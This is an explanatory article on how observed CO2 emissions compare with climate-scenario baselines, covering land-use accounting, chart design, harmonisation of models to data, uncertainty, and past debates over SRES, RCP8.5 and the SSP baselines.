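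If the old estimate of land-use emissions was around 5.5 billion tonnes a year, a 25% cut removes about 1.4 billion tonnes, or roughly 3% of total CO2. That is about three times the reported 1% difference between RCP8.5 and actual emissions. The revision would therefore leave the scenario a few per cent too high, as Hausfather and Peters's argument implies.

Modellers now check the components of a scenario's emissions as well as the total. IAMC's *Historical Vetting|Emissions|CO2|AFOLU|Land*, for example, compares land-use CO2 with historical estimates. These tests help, but their tolerances are wide. The invented scenario above, with fossil CO2 8% too high, would easily pass the 20% limit for energy and industry.

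The same care is needed when emissions are above the scenarios. Katz-Rosene (2026), in *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before*, points out that CO2 emissions are now higher than in all the main CMIP7 scenarios, even High. If the emissions line includes land use, part of the excess comes from the fires in south-east Asia. Land-use emissions are set to rise by about 0.7 billion tonnes in 2026, while fossil CO2 falls by about 0.2 billion. A scenario with smooth land-use emissions can't reproduce the rise in an El Niño year, so missing it isn't evidence that the scenario's energy assumptions are too optimistic.

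### Whose forest is it?

Two charts that both include land use can count it differently. Trees grow faster when the air contains more CO2. Bookkeeping models and most integrated assessment models count the extra carbon that forests absorb for this reason as part of nature's response, not as a reduction in human emissions. Many governments do count it as a reduction if the forest is on land they classify as managed, so their inventories show lower emissions than the models do for the same forest.

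*Critical adjustment of land mitigation pathways for assessing countries’ climate* puts the difference at about 5.5 billion tonnes of CO2 a year worldwide, with the national inventories lower. If an analyst adds up countries' own figures and plots them against a cone of model paths, emissions look about 5 billion tonnes too low. To make the two comparable, the study converts the models' paths to the inventories' accounting. Paths that limit warming to 1.5 or 2°C then have 120 to 192 billion tonnes less cumulative emissions before net zero, although the amount of fuel burned in them does not change.

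The UNFCCC faced this problem when it put countries' pledges beside its cone in November 2025. The secretariat adjusted land-use emissions to match those in the IPCC's scenarios and added international shipping and aviation, according to a footnote. Its table gives the result with and without land use. The 2019 levels below are calculated from the rounded percentages, so they could be off by about 0.3 billion tonnes.

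| Billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent | Without land use | With land use | Land use alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 53.1 | 55.6 | 2.5 |
| 2035, if countries meet their pledges | 49.4 | 48.9 | −0.5 |
| **Change** | **−3.7 (−7%)** | **−6.7 (−12%)** | **−3.0** |

Land use accounts for less than 5% of 2019 emissions but nearly half of the promised cut, because the pledges would turn the world's managed land from a source of CO2 into a small sink. Emissions from everything else would fall by 7%, with a range of 1% to 13%.

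The 12% and the cone both include land use, so comparing them is fair. But the 12% is not a cut in emissions from power stations, cars, factories and farms alone. The UNFCCC table makes that misreading easier because it contains a second 12% figure, which excludes land use but covers only the 113 countries that had submitted new pledges.

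## How do axes, start years and joins change what readers see?

Even when a line and a cone count the same emissions, how they are drawn affects what readers conclude. For example, a no-policy baseline and real emissions of fossil CO2 might both start at 37 billion tonnes in 2025, with the baseline growing by 1.5% a year and real emissions by 0.8%. By 2035 the baseline would reach about 43 billion tonnes and real emissions about 40.1 billion, a gap of about 2.9 billion tonnes, or 7%.

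### The same gap on different axes

On a chart 10 cm tall, the height of that gap depends on the range of the vertical axis:

| Vertical axis, billion tonnes | When a chart-maker might use it | Gap as share of height | Gap on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 130 | To fit SSP5-8.5 up to 2100 | 2% | 2 mm |
| 0 to 60 | To fit the newer High scenario up to 2100 | 5% | 5 mm |
| 0 to 45 | For a chart ending in 2035 | 6% | 6 mm |
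| 30 to 45 | For a chart ending in 2035, with the axis cut | 19% | 19 mm |

On the first chart, the gap is about as tall as two thick pencil lines. On the last, it dominates the picture.

The chart's end year matters too. On a 16 cm wide chart that starts in 2000, the decade from 2025 to 2035 takes up 4.6 cm if the chart ends in 2035 and 1.6 cm if it ends in 2100. Ending in 2100 also means the vertical axis has to cover a wider range to fit the top of the cone, so the decade's observations are compressed vertically as well, to make room for 65 years that have none.

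By 2100 the two paths are at 114 and 67 billion tonnes, and the gap between them takes up 36% of the tall axis. Most of the visible difference on such a chart comes from assuming that both growth rates last for 75 years.

The cone is also very narrow in the years when it can be compared with observations. A cone spanning the growth rates of the SSP baselines (roughly −0.5% to 1.6% a year) is 8 billion tonnes wide after ten years and 97 billion tonnes wide by 2100, so a reader looking at the whole chart mostly sees the wide end.

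A chart can honestly use a vertical axis that starts at zero, which shows that a decade of slower growth changed emissions by only a few per cent, or a cut axis, which makes the change in trend visible. For a ten-year comparison, a chart that ends soon after the last observation is more informative than one that runs to 2100. Printing the gap in tonnes lets readers check their impression of either chart.

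### Annual, cumulative, indexed or growth rates

A chart-maker can also show the same two paths in other units. For 2035, the four common versions look like this:

| Version | Baseline | Real emissions | Axis | Gap as share of height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual emissions, billion tonnes | 43.0 | 40.1 | 0 to 45 | 6% |
| Cumulative from 2025, billion tonnes | 399 | 385 | 0 to 400 | 3% |
| Index, 2025 = 100 | 116 | 108 | 100 to 120 | 39% |
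| Growth rate, % a year | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 to 2 | 35% |

As in the dispute over RCP8.5, the cumulative version hides most of the difference.

Index charts often start their axis at 100, which cuts off the first 100 points without making the chart look truncated. On an axis from 0 to 120, the gap would take up 7% of the height.

Plotting growth rates shows the difference between the two paths from the first year, but real growth is erratic. The growth rate of fossil CO2 emissions is on course to drop by 1.6 percentage points between 2025 and 2026, more than twice the difference between the two paths' growth rates.

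### Where the line starts

According to Carbon Brief, total CO2 emissions grew by 1.7% a year in the decade before 2016 and by 0.3% a year from 2016 to 2025. On a chart that starts in 2006, emissions climb by about a fifth and then nearly level off, so readers can see the slowdown. A chart that starts in 2016 shows only a nearly flat line, so readers can't see that emissions used to grow faster.

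Start years matter even more near a recession. Fossil CO2 emissions fell by roughly 1% in 2009, after the financial crisis, and by roughly 5% in 2020, during the pandemic, and rose by about 5% the year after each fall. Suppose emissions were a round 37 billion tonnes in 2019 and fell by 5% to 35.2 billion in 2020. The Global Carbon Project's figure for 2025 is 38.4 billion. Average growth to 2025 would then be 0.6% a year if measured from 2019, slower than the lower path in the example, but 1.8% a year if measured from 2020, faster than the baseline.

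A chart that ends in a bad year has the opposite problem. A 5% fall is about 1.9 billion tonnes, and in the example slower growth takes seven years to produce a gap of that size.

How long should a dip affect the comparison? *A Regression-Based Approach to the CO2 Airborne Fraction* (2023), a statistical paper about how much emitted CO2 stays in the air, examined yearly emissions from 1959 to 2022. It found that they fit a random walk with drift:

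this year's emissions = last year's emissions + average yearly increase + random shock

This model treats shocks as independent of one another, so after a bad year emissions resume their usual growth from the lower level. A recession would therefore leave the line permanently below the cone, even if policy never changed.

The rebounds of 2010 and 2021 don't fit this pattern well, because emissions recovered most or all of the previous drop within a year. Two events in more than sixty years are probably too few to show up in the statistical test. The model describes ordinary years reasonably well, but it may overestimate how long the effect of a sudden shutdown lasts.

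### Joining a model to the data

The left edge of a cone should meet the observed line, but a model's starting value often doesn't match the data. Gidden, Fujimori and colleagues (2018) explain why in *A Methodology and Implementation of Automated Emissions Harmonization*. Models calibrate to different historical data sets, some of them very uncertain. Their base years can be older than the latest inventories, and they divide the world into different regions and sectors.

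Suppose a model starts at 37 billion tonnes in 2025, while the data show 35.5 billion. If a chart plots both without adjustment, real emissions start 1.5 billion tonnes below the baseline. That difference equals about four years of growth at 1%, and more than half of the gap that opens over ten years in the earlier example.

Harmonisation removes the jump by adjusting the model's path to pass through the observed value. The simplest methods multiply every year's emissions by the ratio of data to model, here 35.5 ÷ 37 = 0.959, or subtract the same 1.5 billion tonnes from every year. A run that reaches 100 billion tonnes in 2100 then ends at 95.9 or 98.5 billion.

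Other methods let the adjustment fade, so that the path returns to the model's original numbers by a chosen year. Gidden and colleagues use a factor β that falls in a straight line from 1 in the join year to 0 in the convergence year:

β = 1 − (years since the join ÷ years from join to convergence)

harmonised value = model value × [1 + β × (ratio − 1)]

If the join is in 2025 and convergence is in 2080, β in 2035 is 1 − 10/55 = 0.82. A model value of 43.0 billion tonnes in 2035 then becomes a harmonised value of 43.0 × [1 + 0.82 × (0.959 − 1)] = 41.6 billion tonnes.

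The table compares each method's result for the same run with real emissions, which grow by 0.8% a year from 35.5 billion tonnes to 38.5 billion in 2035.

| Method | 2025 | 2035 | 2100 | Above real emissions in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harmonisation | 37.0 | 43.0 | 100 | 4.5 |
| Multiply by the ratio in every year | 35.5 | 41.3 | 95.9 | 2.8 |
| Subtract 1.5 in every year | 35.5 | 41.5 | 98.5 | 3.0 |
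| Ratio, fading out by 2080 | 35.5 | 41.6 | 100 | 3.1 |
| Ratio, fading out by 2035 | 35.5 | 43.0 | 100 | 4.5 |

The last method is the most misleading for a ten-year comparison. The lines meet in 2025, but the full original mismatch returns by 2035, so the baseline appears to grow by 1.9% a year rather than the model's 1.5%.

In practice, nobody adjusts one global line. Teams harmonise each combination of region, sector and gas separately, which can mean tens of thousands of choices. Experts used to make these choices by hand. Gidden and colleagues built a program called aneris to make them by rule:

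- If the model and the data are close in the join year, the adjustment fades out.
- If they differ by more than 50%, the program generally applies the ratio throughout the century.
- If past emissions swing widely from year to year, as fire emissions do, the adjustment fades very slowly, so that one unusual year doesn't distort the path.
- If the model has zero emissions where the data show some, the program adds a constant, because no ratio can fix a zero.

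The second rule can have large effects on individual regions. If a model has 10 million tonnes of methane for a region and the data show 25 million, the rule multiplies every later value by 2.5.

These effects are mostly small across whole scenarios. In a test on two scenarios from one model, over 96% of total emissions harmonised satisfactorily, and the effect on long-term climate results was negligible, which is reassuring for modellers studying the climate in 2100. A ten-year comparison is more sensitive, because a difference of one billion tonnes is a third of the gap being measured.

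### What a later join hides

Joining the scenarios to newer data moves the starting point of the cone and removes any difference from real emissions that had already built up. Suppose real emissions were 36 billion tonnes in 2015 and grew by 0.8% a year, while a baseline from that year grew by 1.5%. By 2026 the baseline is 3.1 billion tonnes above real emissions. If modellers restart the baseline from 2023 data at the same growth rate, the difference in 2026 is only 0.8 billion tonnes.

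| Join year | Gap in 2023 | Gap in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 2023 | 0 | 0.8 |

Both charts can be correct. The first shows how well the 2015 baseline has matched real emissions, and the second shows where emissions might go from here. A chart that joins the baseline to real emissions in 2023 can't show whether the world did better than people expected in 2015.

These are the join years of the previous and newest sets of climate scenarios. Van Vuuren and colleagues would have preferred 2025 for the new set, but data for all the necessary gases and pollutants were not yet available, and the scenarios had to continue the same historical record that climate models use for the past. Because the new set joins later than the previous one, its observed record includes the pandemic and recent changes in natural gas use.

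They had good reason to move the join, because the previous scenarios took about five years to get from the modellers' output to the final climate model runs. Some of the "future" years had passed before climate researchers could use the results.

Katz-Rosene finds that the world is best aligned with SSP2-4.5 among the older scenarios. Emissions are higher than in any of the new scenarios, but he adds that the margins are "razor thin" and that the world is no further from the Low-to-Negative scenario than from High. Such small differences are expected because the new scenarios have had only a year to diverge.

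Soon after scenarios separate, a small change in the data can put the line for real emissions outside the whole set. The Global Carbon Project's latest revision, made after the scenarios were finished, added about 0.3 billion tonnes a year to past fossil emissions. That could explain little of a gap on a chart that runs to 2100, but it is large compared with the distance between scenarios that separated a year ago.

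Joining a baseline to real emissions in an unusual year can distort all its later values. If a modeller had used the ratio method to join a baseline to 2020 emissions, which the pandemic had lowered, it would be about 5% too low for the whole century. Real emissions would then have risen above the baseline in 2021, when the economy reopened.

### Points every five or ten years

Integrated assessment models usually report results for every fifth or tenth year, and chart-makers connect the points with straight lines. This makes little difference when emissions grow steadily. In the first example's baseline, the straight line from 2025 to 2035 is 0.1 billion tonnes above the true curve at its midpoint. But if a scenario peaks between two reported years, the chart does not show the true peak.

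A chart-maker may plot observed emissions only every five years to match the scenario data. If the points are 2005, 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2025, the fall in 2009 disappears and the pandemic drop looks ten years wide, because straight lines connect 2020 to 2015 and 2025. Plotting real emissions for every year avoids this, and the scenario's values can still be shown as dots at five-year intervals.

### When the past changes

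Estimates of observed emissions also change after publication. In November 2025, *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions to set new record in 2025* (Hausfather and Friedlingstein, 2025) gave a projection of 38.1 billion tonnes of fossil CO2 for that year. A year later, the figure for 2025 was 38.4 billion. The Global Carbon Project now projects 38.2 billion for 2026.

Emissions fall by 0.4% within the new edition. A chart-maker who adds only the new figure to last year's spreadsheet will instead show a rise of 0.1 billion tonnes.

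Land-use data are even less stable. *Global Carbon Budget 2025* corrected its method for land-use emissions and its estimates of how much CO2 the land and oceans absorb. *A Regression-Based Approach to the CO2 Airborne Fraction* found that yearly changes in total emissions became more variable in the early 1990s. The paper attributes this mostly to the land-use estimates, so some of the added variability on a chart probably comes from how researchers estimate emissions.

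If a scenario was joined to the older data in 2015 and researchers later raise the figure for every year by 0.3 billion tonnes, the observed line moves up while the scenario cone stays where it was. The gap between them shrinks, although the estimated growth in emissions hasn't changed. The analyst should harmonise the scenario again to the revised 2015 value, or compare growth since 2015 instead of levels.

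### How long before a gap means something?

In the first example, the gap starts at zero and reaches 1.4 billion tonnes after five years, 2.9 billion after ten and 6.5 billion after twenty. One way to judge the gap is to check when it exceeds the stated error in the emissions data. The CO2 errors in the table below come from *Global Carbon Budget 2026*. For all greenhouse gases, *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026) gives average emissions of 54.6 billion tonnes a year for 2015 to 2024, plus or minus 5.5 billion.

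| Emissions counted | Error, billion tonnes | Years until the gap exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil CO2, one standard error | 1.8 | 6 to 7 |
| Fossil CO2, two standard errors | 3.6 | 12 |
| Fossil and land-use CO2, one standard error | 3.2 | 11 |
| Fossil and land-use CO2, two standard errors | 6.4 | 20 |
| Total greenhouse gases | 5.5 | 17 |

The table assumes that only fossil CO2 differs between the paths.

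These waiting times are too long in one respect, because much of the error is the same every year. If the accounts overstate how much carbon a tonne of coal contains, they overstate it in both 2025 and 2035, and harmonising the baseline to the 2025 data gives it the same bias. The comparison then depends on the errors that change from year to year. If those are, say, 0.4 billion tonnes, the error in the change between two years is √2 × 0.4 = 0.57 billion. The gap exceeds twice that after a little over four years.

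They are also too short because emissions change unpredictably even when measured correctly. In a random walk, yearly shocks accumulate, and their combined standard deviation grows with the square root of time. If a typical yearly shock is 0.8 billion tonnes (about 2% of emissions, again chosen for illustration), the standard deviation is 2.5 billion tonnes after ten years. The gap of 2.9 billion is then only slightly larger than what chance alone would often produce. The gap takes about 23 years to exceed two standard deviations.

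Bigger differences in growth rate show up much sooner. The SSP baselines range roughly from growth of 1.6% a year to a decline of 0.5%, and the gap between those two paths exceeds two standard deviations after a little over four years. A few years of data can therefore count against the most extreme growth rates in a cone, but telling neighbouring scenarios apart takes decades.

Measuring CO2 in the air provides an independent check on emissions accounts, but it is too coarse for this purpose. According to *Global Carbon Budget 2026*, the atmosphere gained about 13 billion tonnes less CO2 in 2025 than in 2024, although fossil emissions rose, because the land had recovered from El Niño and absorbed more. Estimates of yearly and decadal changes in the carbon cycle still disagree by up to about 3.7 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, which is more than the ten-year gap in the example.

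### What readers take from these charts

*The unseen uncertainties in climate change* (McMahon, Stauffacher and Knutti, 2015) tested how people read a well-known scenario chart from the IPCC's 2007 assessment. The chart shows global temperature, not emissions. Three coloured lines stand for three scenarios, with shading around each for the spread between climate models. A fourth line shows what would happen if greenhouse gas concentrations stayed at their 2000 level. Grey bars on the right give wider ranges.

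The researchers emailed 129 people and interviewed the 43 who agreed, for about 50 minutes each. Three were climate scientists. The others included members of parliament, officials, journalists, graphic designers and academics from other fields, a group similar to the chart's intended audience. Interviewers asked people to give the chart's main message, read off values and explain the shading, then scored the answers for accuracy.

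None of the 40 non-specialists could clearly separate the chart's uncertainty about which scenario the world will follow from its uncertainty about how strongly the climate will respond. Many thought each coloured line was a different climate model. Reading the axes was less of a problem. The non-specialists averaged 0.76 on that, where higher is better, while the whole sample averaged 0.29 on understanding the chart.

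Most of these readers thought the shading and the bars showed scientific error. A physicist called the errors "huge", and a mathematics professor took this to mean that the data were meaningless. Many also mistook the lowest line for the best outcome the world could aim for, although it was an idealised case that no policy could produce. They trusted the data anyway, partly because the chart looked scientific.

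Readers who made the same mistake with an emissions chart would take a no-policy cone for the error range of a forecast, and a line below it for the modellers' failure. This is an inference from a temperature chart, and McMahon and colleagues caution that their results apply only to the people they interviewed. Because they showed everyone the same chart, they can't say which part of the design caused the confusion, and they recommend controlled experiments with different versions.

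*Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2020) tested the effect of axes by showing charts with different axis ranges to people online and asking how large the differences looked. Differences looked larger when the axis was cut, on both line and bar charts, even when a visual cue marked the cut. The 30-to-45 chart in the first example would probably have the same effect, but the study did not test emissions charts.

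The closest evidence on shaded cones comes from hurricane maps, where a widening cone shows the range of paths the storm's centre might take. Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017), in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, found that people can mistake the width of the cone for the size of the storm. People had a better sense of where the storm was likely to go when they saw individual possible tracks, but they paid too much attention to any single track that crossed the place they were asked about. Drawing the separate scenarios inside an emissions cone might help readers see that it is a collection of model runs, but one line could also attract too much attention.

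Scenario makers don't use shading consistently either. In one figure, Van Vuuren and colleagues shade 8 billion tonnes of CO2 on either side of each expected emissions path, but in the temperature panel they shade the middle third of the climate model's results. Readers need the caption to know that the emissions band isn't a probability range. The band is 16 billion tonnes wide, more than five times the ten-year gap in the example.

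None of these studies showed readers a line of real emissions leaving a no-policy cone, so how people interpret that particular picture remains untested.

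## How have past baselines compared with actual emissions?

Critics have judged the IPCC's scenarios too high, then too low, then too high again. In the early 2000s, after a decade of slow growth, Ian Castles and David Henderson argued that the scenarios overstated future emissions. By 2010 other researchers were warning that emissions had outrun them, and by 2020 the complaint was that the highest scenarios were far too high. These verdicts followed the growth rate of fossil CO2, usually a few years late:

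| Period | Average growth in fossil CO2, % a year |
|---|---|
| 1992–1998 | 0.6 |
| 1999–2012 | 2.6 |
| 2013–2018 | 0.8 |
| **1990–2018** | **1.7** |

According to the Global Carbon Project's *Key Targets 2025* (2025), emissions growth peaked at around 3% a year during the 2000s and slowed to 0.8% a year over the latest decade. Twice, people concluded from a few years of data that the scenarios were too high or too low, and then the trend changed.

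### Had emissions passed the worst case?

The baselines that scientists argued about in the 2000s came from the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES), which the IPCC published in 2000. It contained forty scenarios without climate policy, grouped by storyline. The IPCC picked six as "illustrative", and climate modellers ran those.

In 2007 Michael Raupach and colleagues reported that emissions had been growing faster since 2000. China and other developing economies were burning much more coal, and efficiency gains elsewhere didn't make up for it. Corinne Le Quéré and colleagues published an update in 2009. Some readers concluded from the two papers that emissions were higher than in any of the IPCC's climate projections, and that the projections might therefore understate future warming.

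Manning, Edmonds and colleagues objected in *Misrepresentation of the IPCC CO2 emission scenarios* (2010) that emissions should be compared with the illustrative scenarios, because climate projections used those, and that recent emissions were within the range of these scenarios. They added that the recession seemed to have brought emissions back towards the middle of that range.

Three of the researchers whose work had started the argument, Le Quéré, Raupach and Canadell, replied within weeks in *Recent trends in CO2 emissions* (2010). They explained that they had compared emissions with the average of all the model runs for each storyline. Emissions were above every one of those averages but below one of the six illustrative scenarios.

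An invented example shows how both sides could be right. Three models each run three storylines, and the IPCC picks one run per storyline, shown in bold, as the illustrative scenario.

| Emissions in 2010, billion tonnes | Fossil-heavy | Balanced | Non-fossil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | **31** | 30 | 29 |
| Model Q | 35 | **34** | 33 |
| Model R | 32 | 31 | **30** |
| Average of the three models | 32.7 | 31.7 | 30.7 |

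Suppose real emissions are 33.5 billion tonnes. That is above all three averages but below the "balanced" illustrative scenario, so one team could report that emissions have exceeded every storyline while another reports that nothing unforeseen has happened. Both would agree that emissions are higher than in seven of the nine runs.

Le Quéré and colleagues conceded that emissions had not passed every IPCC projection, that their charts had not been clear enough, and that their results did not support the claim that the IPCC had underestimated warming. They also accepted that averaging models has drawbacks. One model may assume that farmland expands and another that it shrinks, and averaging the two loses the link between each assumption and the gases that go with it. Averaging also makes trends harder to trace to their causes. But they thought these problems mattered little for a study of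 CO2 alone.

They stood by their finding that emissions were near the top of the range. Growth averaged 3% a year from 2000 to 2009, even with the recession year included, which was faster than in 35 of the 40 scenarios (or 34 if the growth rate is calculated from the first and last years alone instead of a line fitted through all of them). Manning and colleagues did not really contest this, since saying that the recession had brought emissions "back toward the middle" implies that they had been some way above it.

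The recession argument soon failed because emissions recovered in 2010. Le Quéré and colleagues had a better reason to take the emissions growth of the 2000s seriously, since new coal plants run for decades and so commit a country to high emissions. But growth slowed soon afterwards, even though those plants are still there.

Manning and colleagues compared emissions with the illustrative scenarios. This is the better way to test whether climate projections started from emissions that were too low, because modellers had run those scenarios, not the averages. The averages are better for testing whether the world was emitting more than modellers in general had expected.

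Neither comparison shows how far off the scenarios were on one driver of emissions, the CO2 emitted per dollar of world output. According to *Carbon dioxide emission-intensity in climate projections*, it rose by 0.37% a year in the 2000s. All the main scenarios had it falling, by 0.1% a year in the closest case and by 0.3 to 1.75% in the others. The error is hard to see in a chart of the levels, because the scenarios and the data started from different values and the lines happened to run close together. CO2 per dollar had fallen through the 1990s, and early data from the 2010s suggested that it had begun to fall again.

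### Why the choice of model matters more at first

The A1 scenarios in SRES all assume fast economic growth, but they differ in the energy that supplies it. A1FI relies on fossil fuels, A1T on non-fossil sources, and A1B on a mixture. Averaged across models, A1FI has the highest emissions and A1T the lowest, as one would expect. Among all the illustrative scenarios, however, A1B had the highest emissions from 2000 to 2010. Le Quéré and colleagues attribute this mostly to quirks of the model that produced the scenario.

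The scenarios' ranking in 2010 did not predict their ranking later in the century. A1B's emissions peak and then decline, whereas A1FI's keep rising and give it the highest cumulative total of the three. Actual emissions were close to A1B's in 2008, but that match reflected one model's first decade and was little evidence that the world would follow A1B to 2100.

Emissions under different storylines diverge slowly, through small differences in growth rates. Whether a storyline ends in 2100 with cheap solar power or a return to coal, most of the power stations that will be running in ten years already exist, and so do most of the adults who will use them. Results from different models differ from the start, because modelling teams calibrate to different data and make different choices about how fast one fuel can replace another.

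Suppose emissions start at 37 billion tonnes in two storylines and grow by 1% a year in one and 1.5% in the other. Suppose also that two models' estimates for the same storyline always differ by 3 billion tonnes.

| Years after the start | Gap between storylines, same model | Gap between models, same storyline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 3 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 3 |
| 75 | 35.6 | 3 |

The choice of model matters more than the choice of storyline for about the first 14 years. That period could easily last 20 years or more if the gap between the models were larger or the storylines were more similar. Harmonising both models to observed emissions in the same year would remove a constant gap, but it would not correct a model whose emissions grow too fast in the first decade.

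The SSP baselines have a related weakness. Burgess and colleagues point out that the baselines' income projections up to 2018 rest largely on forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). If the IMF was too optimistic, the projections in all five storylines were too high, and comparing them with actual incomes can't show which storyline the world is following.

### The reversal

Emissions had risen by about 30% in a decade when modellers published RCP8.5 in 2011, and in 2013 some researchers still wondered whether even the highest RCP was too low. But growth was already slowing. Emissions grew by 0.8% a year over the decade to 2024. If they had kept growing by 3% a year, annual emissions in 2024 would have been about 9 billion tonnes higher.

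By January 2020, when Hausfather and Peters published their comment in *Nature*, critics were instead saying that baselines were too high. Hausfather and Peters expected actual fossil CO2 emissions to fall further below RCP8.5 even if governments added no new policies. They proposed RCP4.5 or RCP6.0 as more realistic baselines, with about 3°C of warming by 2100. According to Scientific American, they worried, among other things, that an unreasonably high scenario makes the Paris goals look harder to reach than they are.

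The climate scientist Michael Mann was unconvinced. In *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading* (2020), he noted that a newspaper opinion piece dismissing the need for rapid cuts relied heavily on an earlier article by Hausfather that made a similar argument. That is a fair warning about how people use such findings, but it has no bearing on whether coal use will grow as RCP8.5 assumed. In the same 2020 exchange, Schwalm and his co-authors defended RCP8.5 by also counting land-use emissions.

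When modellers dropped the highest emissions scenario in 2026, President Trump posted that the UN's climate committee, the IPCC, had admitted its projections were wrong. But RCP8.5 came from a modelling group, not the IPCC.

Burgess and colleagues made the most systematic comparison. They compared actual growth in energy CO2 emissions with growth in the baselines from the IPCC's 2014 database and in the SSP baselines, from 2005, when most of the scenarios begin, to 2017. Actual emissions grew more slowly than in 83% of the 2014 baselines and 73% of the SSP baselines.

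Those figures are nearly the reverse of the earlier ones. In the 2000s, emissions had grown faster than in 35 of 40 scenarios, or 88%. The two periods overlap from 2005 to 2009. The results differ partly because the data changed and partly because the scenarios did, as many modellers had by the 2010s started from the higher emissions of the boom years. Roger Pielke Jr. was on both sides of the argument, having co-authored the Burgess study after writing in 2008 that baselines assumed too much progress without climate policy.

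The percentages also mean that 17% of the 2014 baselines and 27% of the SSP baselines grew no faster than real emissions. Real emissions were therefore near the bottom of the cone but still within it.

### What did the baselines get wrong?

Burgess and colleagues used the Kaya identity to find out which assumption was responsible. For each of its four factors, they calculated an average growth rate:

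g = 100 × [ln(value in the final year) − ln(value in 2005)] ÷ number of years

The growth error is the baseline's rate minus the observed one:

E = g (projected) − g (observed)

A positive E means the factor grew faster in the baseline than in reality. Because the factors' growth rates add together, their errors do too. The invented figures below illustrate this.

| | Baseline, % a year | Observed, % a year | Error E |
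|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| GDP per person | 2.3 | 1.4 | +0.9 |
| Energy per GDP | −0.9 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| CO2 per unit of energy | 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| **CO2** | **2.7** | **1.8** | **+0.9** |

An error of 0.9 points a year makes the baseline about 11% too high after 12 years. The negative error for energy per GDP is partly due to the income error, because dividing by too high a GDP tends to make energy per dollar too low.

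The real results followed much the same pattern. The baselines were accurate on population and, for the world as a whole, on energy per GDP. They were slightly too high on CO2 per unit of energy in almost every region. Most of the gap came from income per person, which the SSP baselines overestimated in every region. Most of the 2014 baselines also overestimated it in every region except Asia.

Most scenarios report only every five or ten years, so Burgess and colleagues compared projected growth from 2005 to 2020 with observed growth from 2005 to 2017. Because of this small mismatch, a change in a baseline's growth rate between 2017 and 2020 shows up as an error.

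The financial crisis seems to explain much of the income error in some regions, but not in others. When Burgess and colleagues left out 2008 and 2009, the error almost disappeared in the rich countries of the OECD and shrank a good deal in the former Soviet Union, but it hardly changed elsewhere. In the Middle East and Africa, the shortfall seems better explained by the Arab Spring and the war in Syria, and in Latin America by Venezuela's economic collapse.

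All of these could be called bad luck, but Burgess and colleagues argue that bad luck of some kind is normal. Recessions tend to be deeper than booms are high, so a forecast that leaves them out will be too high on average, even if nobody can say when the next one will come. A cone made of smooth growth paths has the same bias, so even without any climate policy, real emissions will tend to drift towards its lower part.

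They also asked whether incomes could catch up. Fifteen years of error E leave incomes behind by 15 × E percentage points of growth. To close that gap over the 20 years to 2040, growth has to beat the baseline by 15/20, or 0.75, of E every year. Over the 80 years to 2100 the extra is only 15/80, or 3/16:

growth needed to 2040 = baseline growth + 0.75 × E

growth needed to 2100 = baseline growth + 3/16 × E

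With a baseline rate of 2.3% and the error of 0.9 from the example, incomes would have to grow by about 3% a year to catch up with the baseline by 2040, or about 2.5% a year to catch up by 2100. Recent statistical projections of worldwide growth in income per person to 2100 range from roughly 1% to 3% a year. Burgess and colleagues therefore concluded that incomes were unlikely to catch up with the baselines by 2040 but might by 2100. Catching up by 2040 looked hardest for Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and the former Soviet Union, which would need growth at or above the top of the range a panel of economists expected.

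Burgess and colleagues compared the baselines for 2020 to 2040 with the IEA's 2019 outlook. The most consistent gap was in CO2 per unit of energy, and income was no longer the main difference. This ratio grew faster, or fell more slowly, in all the SSP baselines than in either of the IEA's two main scenarios. Coal is the clearest example, with use per person falling in the IEA's outlook even under current policies but rising again in the high baselines.

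That finding is weaker evidence because it comes from comparing two sets of projections. The IEA also bases its income projections on the IMF's, so the similar income growth in the two sets doesn't show that either is right. The IEA's projections include existing climate policies while the baselines mostly don't, so part of the gap would exist even if both sets of modellers agreed about everything else.

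So far, coal has followed neither the path assumed in the high baselines nor the overall path projected in the IEA's 2019 outlook. Carbon Brief reports that coal emissions are still rising slightly.

### Three decades instead of twelve years

Manning and colleagues had argued that scenarios describe long-term trends, so it makes sense to test them over a longer period. Pedersen, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions*, compared fossil CO2 emissions since 1990 with four generations of scenarios, from 1990, 1992, 2000 and the 2010s. Van Vuuren, a co-author, had helped create the latest generation.

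They found that emissions had mostly stayed near the middle of the ranges. Phases of fast and slow growth had cancelled out, and financial crises seemed to have had no lasting effect. The exception was the 1990 set, which had no high-growth scenario and which emissions had exceeded after 2000. Its highest path, a middle-of-the-road one, grew by 1.7% a year from 1985 to 2020, while actual emissions grew by 1.8%.

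The middle scenarios of 1992 were the most accurate, with global emissions, energy use and economic growth all close to what happened. But regional errors partly offset each other in the world total. The scenarios of 1992 and 2000 underestimated growth outside the OECD, while emissions inside the OECD were at or below the low end of the projections. This may be partly because factories moved from richer to poorer countries, which shifts emissions between the two groups but changes the world total much less.

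The 1992 scenarios were also too optimistic about cleaner energy. They projected that non-fossil energy would grow by 2.8 to 4.9% a year, but it grew by only 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2017, the same rate as fossil energy. Fossil fuels therefore supplied about 82% of the world's energy in both years. Nuclear power fell short of almost all the scenarios, and wind and solar were still too small to make up the difference. Critics who say modellers underestimated renewables are mostly talking about later scenarios and later years.

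Pedersen et al. and Burgess et al. both found that income growth after 2005 was below the SSP baselines and that emissions were at the low end of the baseline range. They disagree about how much weight to give a dozen years of data. Pedersen et al. think it is too early to say that slow growth will last, and that growth could pick up again as it did after 1998.

The long record supports that caution, but it can't settle the argument about today's no-policy ranges. Only scenarios from the 1990s are old enough to compare with about 30 years of emissions, and the ones that matched were middle scenarios, not those at the top of a modern no-policy range. A wide enough range will also contain almost any outcome, so the fact that emissions stayed within the 1992 range for the next 28 years is weak evidence about whether SSP5-8.5 belonged in a range drawn up in 2017.

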